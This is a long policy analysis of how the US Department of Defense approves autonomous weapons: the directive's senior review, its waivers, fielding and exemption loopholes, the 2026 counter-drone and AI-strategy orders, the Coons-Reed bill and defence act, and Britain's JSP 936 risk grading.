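These practices would suit autonomous weapons particularly well. Repeated testing fits software that changes every few weeks better than one large trial near the end. A tester who joined the invented drone's programme early could insist that the drone record what its cameras saw before each attack, a feature that costs much less to add during design than to a finished aircraft. A good digital twin could supply thousands of simulated runs, but the department's policies do not guarantee that testers will get access to one. Data access is already a problem on less complicated projects. Air Force officials working on the T-7A, a training jet, had trouble getting test data in time and moving large files under cybersecurity rules, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

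The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which was to include a process for continuing user feedback in its test plans. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office wrote in its August 2026 letter that the department had carried out none of the 13. Hegseth's November 2025 order to overhaul purchasing calls for modern test facilities but also for less test oversight. Earlier and more frequent testing would give the senior officials much more data on an autonomous weapon, but they would have fewer independent specialists to help them interpret it.

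## How a weapon can reach troops without senior approval

An autonomous weapon can lawfully reach troops without senior review if the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives the review, a unit uses the weapon in an experiment, or the programme that builds it concludes that it is exempt. In 2026 Hegseth issued orders for officials to approve AI and counter-drone weapons faster, and one of them may have created another way around the review.

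### The waiver

Four officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need": the under secretaries for policy, research, and acquisition, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The same officials approve weapons in the review itself. An armed service or a commander at the front must persuade one of them to request the waiver.

The waiver weakens each approver's power to refuse. If the policy under secretary rejects a weapon, the Vice Chairman can ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the approvals, and the directive does not require the other approvers to agree. The research under secretary can also request a waiver of the fielding approval, despite having no other role in it. The 2012 text called for a joint request, which would have prevented both requests.

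The Department of Defense did not define "urgent military need". The phrase clearly fits a base that is attacked every week while a working defence sits in a warehouse, but an official could also apply it to a war that planners expect in five years. The directive does not link the phrase to the department's procedure for urgent purchases, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review afterwards.

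A waiver removes only the two approvals and the conditions that the senior officials would have verified. The rules on human judgment, realistic testing, operator training and legal review appear elsewhere in the directive and still apply. If the Army got a waiver for the hypothetical drone that hunts armoured vehicles, it would still have to test the drone and get a legal review, but no senior official would have to decide whether the drone's mistakes in those tests were acceptable.

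Congress added a check on waivers in its defense act for 2026. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, although the secretary can put details in a classified annex. The requirement also covers "any successor directive", so it will still apply after the revision that the president ordered in June.

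The committees receive notice after the decision, and the section gives them no power to block a waiver. Troops could use a weapon for four weeks before Congress learned of it. The committees also receive a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service says these reports will continue through 2029.

Human Rights Watch calls the waiver a significant loophole. That is a fair description of the wording, but no waiver appears to have become public. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. The outlet inferred that either no programme had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver.

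### When a prototype counts as fielded

The second approval must come before "fielding", which means making the weapon available for operational use and excludes "testing, exercises, or experiments". Calling a weapon a prototype does not avoid the requirement, because the definition expressly includes prototyping efforts. For example, the Army would need the approval before sending 20 prototypes of the invented drone to a unit in a war zone for operational use, but not if the unit were only going to test them.

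| What the unit does with them | Has the Army fielded the drone? |
|---|---|
| Flies them unarmed over a range on its base | No, this is testing |
| Fires them at old vehicles during a training exercise | No, this is an exercise |
| Keeps them armed and ready in case the enemy attacks | Yes, because they are available for operational use even if the unit never launches one |
| Attacks enemy vehicles while engineers record the results | Probably, although the Army could call it an experiment |

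The last case is difficult because the definition treats operational use and experiments as opposites, and an attack can be both. The directive does not resolve this, but the better reading is that attacking a real enemy is operational use, even if engineers also learn from it. Otherwise the Army could put off the second approval indefinitely by collecting data on every strike.

A separate rule narrows this gap by requiring combatant commanders to ensure that nobody uses an autonomous weapon outside the exempt classes without specific approval under the directive. That duty depends on how troops use the weapon, so a commander could not rely on the Army's description of the drones as experimental. But commanders can enforce the rule only if they know that a weapon lacks approval, and a unit that receives prototypes along with a team of engineers may assume that officials in Washington have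 already approved them.

An experimental weapon can also skip the first approval, which is required only when formal development begins. A small batch could therefore go from a laboratory to a unit overseas without either approval, as long as the unit only experimented with it. If the enemy then attacked, the unit might badly need the weapon but would not have permission to use it. Officials could solve this lawfully with a waiver, and could prepare the request before the prototypes leave the United States.

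### When a programme decides that its own weapon is exempt

Most weapons with some autonomy probably avoid the senior review because their builders conclude that the weapons are exempt. Programmes must document that conclusion, whichever purchasing route they use. If an exempt weapon later attacked the wrong target, investigators could compare this record with the weapon that was built.

The record is weaker as a safeguard before an accident. The directive does not specify who signs it, what reasons it must contain or who reads it, and the programme does not have to send a copy to the policy office or the working group. The record also covers only the four exempt classes. If officials decide that targeting software is not a weapon system, the directive does not require them to write down why.

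The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on intended use. Even if a drone's software could choose targets, a programme manager can arguably claim the exemption by writing that an operator will always choose them. The manager may sincerely believe this, but also has a schedule to keep, and review would add two decisions by three busy officials.

Other evidence suggests that someone outside the programme should check its exemption decisions. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) described an October report by Congress's audit office on military AI projects, including some for target recognition. Officials acknowledged that projects did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. Those guidelines are separate from the review rules, so this does not show that programmes have wrongly exempted their weapons.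 Sending each exemption record to the working group would take little work and would let its members see whether similar weapons were receiving different decisions.

### The power to waive "non-statutory requirements"

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on 9 January as a memo from Hegseth to senior leaders. He calls for the newest AI models to reach troops within 30 days of public release. He lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

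Hegseth told the research under secretary to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and has "authority to waive non-statutory requirements". The senior review is required by a directive, not a law, so on a literal reading the board could waive it.

There are good reasons to read the power more narrowly. The strategy does not name the directive, which has its own waiver procedure and reserves that decision for the Deputy Secretary. It would be odd for a general instruction to move the decision to a board under a more junior official without saying so. Hegseth, quoted by Air University, also described the team as escalating obstacles to the Deputy Secretary. On this reading, the board could bring a delayed weapon to the Deputy Secretary, who could waive the review under the directive's procedure.

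The narrower reading is more convincing, but the department should confirm it, because the broader one would have serious consequences. The Deputy Secretary's waiver leaves the directive's rules on testing and legal review in place. Under the broader reading, the board could claim the power to waive many of those rules too, because they are also department policy. The law of war and any testing that Congress requires would still apply. The law on notifying Congress covers waivers "under" the directive, so officials could argue that the board's waivers were issued under the AI strategy and do not have to be reported.

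The strategy also expands activity that falls outside the senior review. It measures success through "continuous field experimentation", and one of its seven lead projects, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting. Breaking Defense took that to imply field experiments with special operations troops. Such experiments are a sensible way to learn what a weapon can do, but they also give more unapproved prototypes to units that may be sent to fight.

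### The counter-drone memos

Hegseth's next major order on approvals concerned weapons that shoot down or jam drones. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) described a memo dated 28 September that requires officials to treat delays in approving these weapons as operational risks. The official summary in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) sets out the main changes:

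- Lawyers should generally finish a legal review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information.
- The services may not repeat a safety review of the same weapon in the same configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Officials should use interim or conditional approvals where testing shows that the risk is low or manageable.
- Anyone who denies a request to use a counter-drone weapon must send the reasons to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the department's counter-drone work.
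- If an official has not acted on a request within 30 days, the person who made it must notify the defense secretary's office.

The summary does not mention the senior review, and many counter-drone weapons would be exempt from it anyway, including jammers and supervised guns that protect a base from attack. The legal and safety reviews that Hegseth wants to speed up are among the few checks left on those weapons.

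Some counter-drone weapons could still need senior approval. The exemption for bases covers "time-critical or saturation attacks", and a drone hovering over a base to take photographs is not obviously attacking it. A gun that automatically shot down such drones might therefore fall outside the exemption, even with an operator supervising it. If the new 30-day rule applies to requests for senior approval, it gives the three officials a deadline that is not in the directive.

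The order makes refusal harder to justify than approval. An official who refuses must explain the decision to an organisation whose job is to get counter-drone weapons into use, while a programme that finds its own weapon exempt does not have to send its reasons to any specific person or office. It is reasonable to require a written account of the harm a delay could cause, but it would be fairer if officials who approve a weapon also had to write down the harm a mistake could cause.

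Under a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance dated 5 November, officials must record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The correction also removed a line about a lawyer for the unmanned systems portfolio helping to coordinate "a fielding review". Completed legal reviews now go to the General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser. Removing the line does not abolish any review, but it leaves less explanation of how a review should happen.

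### New organisations that buy and operate drones

In June, Hegseth created the post of portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who oversees the counter-drone task force and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The group started in late 2025 with $225 million. Trimble reports in *Debrief*, an Aviation Week article, that the 2027 spending plan would give the group $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Even if only a small share of that money went to weapons that choose their own targets, the senior officials could have far more requests to consider.

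The manager is responsible for delivering drones quickly and also has several of the powers that might slow delivery. Under the June memo from the Department of War, the manager sets safety certification standards for the portfolio and oversees operational tests. The manager reports to the Deputy Secretary, who chairs the executive board for unmanned systems and grants waivers of the senior review. Three of the four officials who can request a waiver sit on that board. They could discuss a late programme, request a waiver and get an answer in the same meeting, without the policy under secretary present.

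The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would bring development and operations closer together. Hegseth announced it in September 2026, and its planners want it to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Vincent quotes a mission statement that includes helping to "rapidly build and sustain" unmanned systems and using them to deliver combat power. If the same command built a drone, experimented with it and then fought with it, no handover would mark when the drone was fielded. The commander would need to define that point, for example by requiring senior approval before anyone loads a live warhead outside a test range.

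### Speed, friendly fire and civilian harm

The argument for moving faster is strong. In the June memo, Hegseth wrote that adversaries together produce millions of unmanned systems a year and that the United States had been slow to field its own. Drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. If a base is attacked once a week and approval of its defences is delayed by six months, it will face about 26 attacks without them. By delaying defences, a review that prevents a rare accident could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

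Rushing a weapon into service can also harm people, often friendly troops or civilians. Patriot crews killed three allied airmen in 2003, even though the weapon had been in service for years. Operators have even less reason to trust a newer, less tested weapon to identify targets correctly. The danger is particularly clear over the United States, where an aircraft near a military base is far more likely to be a medical helicopter than an enemy drone.

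In February 2026, Customs and Border Protection staff used a Pentagon laser at Fort Bliss, Texas, to shoot down what they thought were drug-cartel drones, but the objects were metallic party balloons, according to The Cipher Brief. The Federal Aviation Administration later temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport. People made that mistake, so it is not evidence against autonomous weapons in particular. But software that chose its own targets would also have to tell balloons from drones, and it could repeat an error at every base that used it.

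The incident also exposes a gap in the directive, which has rules for transferring autonomous weapons to other countries but none specifically for lending them to another American agency. In November, federal agencies agreed to counter unauthorised drones without compromising civilian safety (Vincent, 2026).

Some of Hegseth's changes save time with little loss of safety. If the Navy has already tested a jammer, the Army gains little by repeating the same test in the same conditions. Interim approvals can also work well if they limit a weapon to closed airspace until more results arrive. The risk grows when officials apply evidence from one setting to another, for example by approving a gun for use near a city because it performed well in a desert.

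The argument for speed is weakest when it is used to justify skipping the senior review. The counter-drone memo lists four causes of delay: permission to connect to military networks, access to radio frequencies, safety reviews and legal reviews. The January strategy lists network permissions, data sharing, testing, contracting, hiring and unspecified "other policies". Neither document names the senior review as a cause of delay. If the 2019 statement was accurate, the review did not delay any weapon in its first seven years.

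## Department policy or statute: who can change the review

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy gave a board the power to waive "non-statutory requirements", and the senior review is one of them. The department's leaders created the review through a directive, which they can amend, replace or cancel without asking Congress. Most federal agencies have to publish a proposed regulation and invite public comment, but the law exempts military functions from that procedure. The directive's waiver also lets the leaders skip the review for an individual weapon without changing the directive.

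A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that two-thirds of each house pass over a veto. The defense secretary cannot rewrite a statute and can waive its requirements only where it allows. If Hegseth decided that an autonomous weapon needed two approvals instead of three, he could have a new directive signed the same day. If a statute required all three, he would have to persuade Congress to amend it.

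Congress already requires the secretary, under the defence act for 2024, to tell the congressional defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive and to explain why. The act for 2026 added a duty to report waivers, which the legal think tank LawAI lists among that act's most important provisions on AI. But neither law requires the department to conduct the review. If the department cancelled the directive without replacing it, it would presumably send the committees an explanation, and would then have no waivers to report.

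### The presidential memorandum

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the order to revise the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and requires an annual review of the directive. According to CSIS, this is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision cycle.

The one-sentence instruction calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and for consistency with the memorandum's general policy. It does not mention the three approvers, the exemptions, the waiver or human judgment, so the department has wide discretion over all of them.

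The general policy could support either a looser or a stricter directive. One part tells agencies to speed up the use of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official who wanted to drop one of the two approvals could cite it. Another part requires every AI system agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Read literally, this requirement is stricter than the 2023 directive, because nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its radio link. The department would probably argue that a boundary and a time limit provide enough control.

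No revised directive is publicly known. In 2023 the department announced the new version publicly, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* called the department a "transparent global leader" in military AI policy. The lack of a similar announcement in 2026 suggests that the update is late but does not prove it, because the memorandum does not require the department to publish the update and separately orders a classified annex on sensitive matters. If the deadline passed without an update, outsiders can do little, because the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court.

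Without a new text, people outside the department can't know whether the approvals, exemptions or waiver will change. Even a one-word edit could matter. Deleting "materiel" from the exemption for supervised defences would exempt guns that fire at people, and changing "and" to "or" in the list of approvers would let one official approve a weapon alone.

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Gallego wrote to Hegseth with six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. Besides friendly fire, he raised a danger that the directive does not mention (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). An enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, hoping that its government would then restrict US forces' access to the bases and airspace they depend on. Gallego asked whether the department had assessed that threat, whether it briefs allies about autonomous weapons on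 their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has staff working to prevent civilian harm.

No reply is publicly known either. A single senator can ask a defense secretary for an explanation but cannot compel one. A committee has more power, because it can issue subpoenas and write conditions into the department's budget.

### Limits set by a supplier

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions lasting up to a year.

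These rules followed a dispute between the department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The January strategy required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Liang, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The department responded in February and March with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

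The two sides disagreed about whether a supplier may add limits to the department's own. The argument for the department is that officials who answer to an elected president are responsible for deciding how to use lawful weapons, and that commanders would struggle to plan operations around terms that vary by supplier. The argument for the company is that businesses can normally decide what to sell and on what terms, and that a developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable. The senior review does not settle the question because it applies to the department, not its suppliers. Congress could settle it by setting the same limits for everyone or by forbidding suppliers to set their own.

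### The Coons-Reed bill

Several members of Congress, most of them Democrats, introduced bills on military AI in early June 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, *S. 4697* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would set design and safety requirements and cover both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons. Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed another bill, and Kelly worked on one with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The bill by Coons and Reed became the most important because the Senate Armed Services Committee based its own draft on it.

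Coons and Reed's bill would make it the department's policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" and AI as far as practicable, under continuous human oversight. It includes many of the directive's conditions, such as those on human judgment, limits of time and area, and risks to non-targets, but would change who decides and how long a decision lasts.

| | 2023 directive | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
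| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who decides at the first review | Under secretaries for policy and research, and the Vice Chairman | Under secretary for research |
| Who decides before fielding | Under secretaries for policy and acquisition, and the Vice Chairman | Under secretary for research, in consultation with the Vice Chairman |
| How long a decision lasts | Until the weapon changes substantially | Three years |
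| What officials can waive | Both approvals, in cases of urgent military need | The updated legal review, during a conflict or for "compelling national interest" |

Only the research under secretary, rather than any of three officials, could stop a weapon by refusing approval. The under secretary would gain a say in the second approval, when test results are available, and one person would be clearly responsible for the decision.

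Choosing the research under secretary would be risky, though, because that official supervises the department's AI office and has orders from Hegseth to run the board that removes obstacles to AI. The same person would be promoting the technology and certifying that it is safe.

The U.S. Senate bill gives the policy under secretary no role. It would turn the directive's working group, which this official's office leads, into an "Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Working Group", but it does not name the group's members. The policy office usually handles questions like Gallego's about bases and allies. The defense secretary could still give that office a seat in the group, but the law would not require it.

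**Prototypes and tests.** The bill would require a review before prototyping, so it would cover the experimental weapons that can now reach a unit overseas without either approval. Officials would also no longer have to decide when formal development starts on the faster purchasing routes. But a small team that wanted to try an idea with six cheap drones would first need a preliminary legal review, a test plan and the under secretary's verification. Some teams would give up, and others would probably relabel their prototypes to avoid the review.

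The bill sets four conditions before fielding, compared with the directive's seven. It moves testing, training and controls into a separate section, which the operational test director would enforce for every weapon the bill covers, whichever purchasing route is used. This would close a large gap in the oversight of middle-tier efforts, but the director's office, which has been cut, would need many more staff.

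An approval under the directive has no expiry date, so a weapon whose design never changes might never go back to the senior officials, even if enemies learn to fool it. A three-year limit on approvals would require the officials to review the weapon again.

But the bill may be weaker than the directive for weapons that change often. It extends a verification to any "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon and treats that variant as verified, so its own variants can qualify. After 36 monthly updates, each substantially similar to the one before, a drone could have little in common with the version that officials verified. The directive's test is better because it compares the weapon with the approved version. The bill also does not specify whether a variant gets its own three-year period.

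The bill, by contrast, would require a new review of any autonomous weapon that officials had approved or exempted under the directive, unless one of the bill's own exceptions applied. Officials would have to treat a weapon already in service "as if it had not been deployed", and the bill includes no transition period.

**Exceptions.** Most of the bill's ten exceptions repeat the directive's exemptions and exclusions. The exception for supervised defences is broader, because it would cover weapons intercepting a fast or massed attack on any target, not just a base with personnel or a crewed vehicle. The exception for non-lethal weapons is narrower and covers only cyber capabilities, so a drone that jammed radars without operator supervision would need review.

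An exception under the bill would also have greater consequences than an exemption does now. Excepted weapons would not have to meet the bill's testing rules or most of its other requirements, but its ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply to them. The bill would therefore add little scrutiny of a Patriot battery like the one that shot down the British Tornado. Only the directive would hold the battery to design and testing standards, and the department could drop those standards.

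The tenth exception covers weapons that nobody continuously monitors, and it depends on the secretary's comparison of them with supervised alternatives. If jamming makes supervision impossible, there may be no supervised weapon for the same job to compare with, and the bill does not specify what happens then.

Any of the four congressional defense committees could block such an exception within 30 days, but this power is legally doubtful. In *INS v. Chadha* in 1983, the Supreme Court held that one house of Congress cannot overturn an executive decision on its own, because an act with legal force must pass both houses and go to the president, and the legal case for a veto by a single committee is even weaker. The department could treat the 30 days as a notice period and go ahead despite an objection, though officials often defer to committees that control their budgets.

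The bill has no general waiver for urgent military need, but it would let the research under secretary temporarily waive the updated legal review required before fielding if the department was deploying the weapon in a conflict. The directive's waiver instead removes the senior approvals and leaves the legal review in place. The directive's approach is better because a weapon deployed in a war is about to be used on people, and a lawyer can review it in days if necessary, as Hegseth's counter-drone order assumes.

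The secretary would report to the committees every January until 2037 on the administration of the law. The current reports on lethal autonomous weapons are due to end eight years earlier. The bill does not specify what the new reports must contain, but even a count of approvals, refusals and exceptions would be useful.

The bill's scope is its least finished part. It requires the same review for every "artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops or fields, without defining that term. Its conditions would make sense for targeting software, which the senior review now largely leaves out, but not for a program that sorts invoices, which has no engagements to complete within a geographic area. One exception covers systems "that are not weapon systems", but it appears in a list of types of autonomous weapon, so lawyers could disagree about whether it exempts software like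 the invoice program.

### The defence act for 2027

A bill like this rarely passes alone. Its best chance is to be included in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy and recommends spending. The House and Senate versions for 2027 took different approaches to autonomous weapons.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June, two days after Coons and Reed introduced their bill. The committee's Republican majority accepted much of that bill's text and substantial parts of Kelly and Subramanyam's bill. According to Liang, the draft would write the directive's existing review process into law and add detailed criteria for testing. It would also prohibit using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it omits Gillibrand's ban on using AI for nuclear targeting. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, published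 by Just Security, Wilbanks and Ramming Chappell (2026) welcomed the steps that members of Congress were taking but found important gaps in the protection of civilians.

The House committee had approved its version on 5 June, the day Trump signed the memorandum. That version would require the department to update its own directive and consider many of the issues in the Senate draft, but it is less specific and leaves more to the department. Under the House approach, the review would remain a policy that the department could change.

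The full House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* on 23 July. The Senate was slower, and in mid-October *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. That month the Center for American Progress urged Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), to include strong rules on military AI in the final act.

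Congress had not passed the FY2027 NDAA by 8 December 2026. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reported that the House Armed Services Committee released what it called the final text that day, and that the House Rules Committee planned to take it up the next day. The Senate wanted to combine the act with other legislation, including a stopgap funding bill that Congress needed by the end of the week. *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (Aviation Week, 2026) reported that both houses had released versions but had not resolved all their differences.

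It is not clear whether the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons survived the negotiations. The first two titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) cover procurement and research, and none of their section headings mentions the senior review. The rules could still appear in a later title, because Coons and Reed wrote them as an amendment to purchasing law, which these acts usually cover there. One heading, for a section on the operational test office, mentions the "availability of annual reports". The department had removed that office's past reports from public view.

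Congress has passed a defence act every year since 1961, so it will probably pass this one. If the final act leaves out the Senate's rules, the Coons-Reed bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Whether the review should be law

The main argument for a statute is that it would last. A president can replace a predecessor's policy with a signature, and Trump's memorandum replaced President Biden's on the same subject after less than 20 months. The directive has been much more durable, as its two approvals and its human judgment standard have survived three changes of president since 2012 without any law to protect them. But as far as is known, the review rarely or never stopped a weapon that anyone badly wanted during that period, so the record is little evidence of what the department would do if the review held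 up a major drone programme.

The annual reviews of the directive could make the rules less stable. They might fix real problems, such as the lack of a procedure for frequent software updates, but they would also give officials who find the approvals inconvenient a yearly chance to remove them. Major weapons programmes are so slow that the directive might be reviewed a dozen times before one starting today delivered anything.

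Those who favour keeping the review in department policy argue that technology changes too quickly for legislation. The Coons-Reed bill gives them some support, because it would put the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon into law just as Bondar and Mande are urging the department to change it. At least one other bill before the U.S. Congress uses nearly the same definition. Drafting mistakes also last longer in a statute. Hegseth's office corrected its counter-drone guidance in less than six weeks, while an undefined term in a law could cause confusion in programmes until Congress amended it. But Congress can amend the law in each year's defence act, and a good statute would include a waiver for emergencies.

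There are also good reasons to leave decisions about individual weapons to the department. The secretary and the commanders answer for a weapon that kills the wrong people, and they may know things about the enemy that they cannot share widely. A committee that blocked a weapon would not have to explain to a unit why it had to fight without the weapon. These reasons are weaker support for letting the department decide whether to hold reviews at all, because the reviews are meant to restrain the officials who would be abolishing them.

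A statute would not automatically give outsiders a role in the review. Under the Coons-Reed bill, a department official would still verify the department's weapons, and the reports would go to congressional committees, but no public version would be required. Congress can also demand information without taking over the review, as it already does for waivers.

A much shorter law could protect the review and avoid most of these problems. It could require at least two senior officials, one of them from outside the offices that develop and buy weapons, to approve an autonomous weapon before the department fields it. The detailed conditions could stay in the directive, where the department can update them. The law could also require the department to publish the directive and to notify the committees 30 days before a change takes effect, instead of up to 30 days afterwards. The committees would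 then have time to hold a hearing or start changing the law while the old rules still applied.

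## How other armed forces review autonomous weapons

The United Kingdom and Australia also control autonomous weapons mainly through policy, but neither appears to send them as a class to a fixed group of senior officials. Britain grades the risk of each military use of AI and refers the riskiest uses to more senior levels. Australia describes human control as spread across a weapon's whole life. Both have joined Additional Protocol I, so unlike the United States they have a treaty duty under Article 36 to review the legality of new weapons.

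### Britain's five grades of risk

The main British text is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). It applies to AI in general, including target-recognition software, planning tools and language models that help with human resources, but not to ordinary search engines or predictive text.

The American senior review, unlike Britain's JSP 936, does not depend on whether a weapon uses AI, so the two cover different systems. Software that recommends targets to an officer normally needs no senior review in the United States but falls within JSP 936. The Harpy may need senior review in the United States but fall outside JSP 936. It is unclear whether British officials would treat its library of radar signals as AI, because the ministry's list of AI techniques is "deliberately vague and incomplete".

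A project team must assess ethical risk at the start, and again if a material change to the project suggests that the risk has changed. Each use of AI receives one of five grades based on the likelihood and severity of harm, and the grade determines who must approve.

| Grade | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant, or ministers "by exception" |
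| Major | A department-wide body, such as the committees for requirements and investment |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation that owns the project, such as the Army, which can delegate the decision |

For this purpose the team uses "residual" risk, meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and work as intended. Suppose a drone would attack the wrong vehicle once in 50 attacks on its own, but once in 1,000 with an operator ready to cancel. The team would grade it on the second figure. This makes some sense, since almost any weapon would look like a severe risk without its safeguards. But nobody has tested the safeguards at the outset, and an enemy who jams the radio leaves the operator unable to cancel. An optimistic team could grade the risk too low, and a lower-ranking person would then check its assessment.

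JSP 936 singles out AI in "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, for special attention. But on the most natural reading, even these projects go to the ministry's central AI policy unit only if their ethical risk is high enough to need top-level ownership. The Army could therefore approve an autonomous weapon by itself if it graded the remaining risk as moderate. An honest assessor would probably not give that grade to a weapon that searches for and attacks people. However, outsiders cannot check the grading criteria, because they are in a second part of the rulebook. *Supporting Resources*, a web page accompanying an ethics tool for defence project teams, says this part is not currently available to the public.

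The British assessment goes further than the American conditions in two respects. If a system has several modes or levels of autonomy, the team must assess the effect on people in all of them, which leaves less room to argue that nobody intends to use the autonomous mode. For risks graded major or above, the team should also record why AI is a better choice than existing technology. This second step is a recommendation, since JSP 936 uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

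### Who is responsible, and the record so far

Each large organisation within the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that every AI project in the organisation has checks. The organisation's board sends the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

When a system passes from its developers to the people who will operate it, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. This handover between organisations is the closest JSP 936 comes to the American approval before fielding, but it does not automatically return the weapon to the department's leaders for review. JSP 936 does require the military to stop using a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

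The officers must also confirm that foreign AI meets British policy, so American approval of a weapon would not be enough. This could become a large part of their work. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write that the country relies on American technology, signed a new partnership on AI and autonomy with Washington in September, and plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. Officers will have little evidence for judging a foreign system if they cannot get the supplier's test data.

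The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a summary of the first assurance statements under these rules, lists 17 organisations with a responsible officer, including the three armed services and the Oil and Pipeline Agency. The ministry calls its progress "formative". The officers do not test or certify systems, and teams manage most risks locally. The most significant problem across all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified people.

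So the ministry has appointed people, and they have filed reports. The summary does not name any weapons or give the number of systems graded, referred to ministers or refused. It ends with a call for the ministry to act on "the report's recommendations", but the published version does not list any.

Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the military uses AI. JSP 936 already requires teams to demonstrate a system's performance with a level of confidence that suits the risk of failure. But its cover note describes much of the document as an "aiming point or ideal end state", and teams that cannot yet comply are expected to understand the risk and plan how they will. People outside the ministry cannot know how many weapons do not yet comply.

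### What the ethics panel may see

Since 2021 the ministry has also had an AI Ethics Advisory Panel that, unlike the American working group, includes members from outside government. Attendees at its December 2025 meeting included academics, an engineer from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, and Richard Moyes, co-founder of Article 36, a group named after the treaty provision.

The panel's terms of reference (Ministry of Defence, 2020) let it scrutinise "principles, policies and frameworks" but give it no power to make decisions. Members receive papers at least 48 hours before a formal meeting and may not share them or reveal details of the discussion. The terms do not entitle them to see the file on a particular weapon or to be told that the ministry has graded one as critical.

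In May 2024 the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency briefed the panel on how they were applying JSP 936, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). A year earlier, one member had told a House of Lords committee that the panel had so far only commented on drafts it received. She said that in 90 minutes "we did not even scratch the surface" of many issues, as quoted in Drone Wars UK's *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee* (2023).

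The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record a similar complaint. Members asked to meet more often at the panel's eleventh meeting, held in December 2025, ten months after the tenth. They also discussed policy revisions and software that supports targeting decisions. Some warned that AI used well before a strike could have an "invisible" influence on the later choice of target. The warning is useful to policymakers, but the panel did not consider any weapon for approval.

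The Ministry of Defence says the second permanent secretary chairs the panel and also decides on the two highest grades of risk. Outside experts can therefore speak directly to the person who approves the most dangerous systems, though they may never know which systems those are. At the end of 2025, following a reorganisation, the ministry had yet to confirm who would chair the panel.

The panel may no longer exist. In June 2026 the UK Government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* announced an AI Expert Advisory Group "building on the foundations" of the panel. The campaign group Drone Wars UK, in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, regards the new group as a replacement and remarks that the ministry apparently prefers experts to ethics. The government says the group will include ethical specialists, but has not said whether they will examine individual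 weapons.

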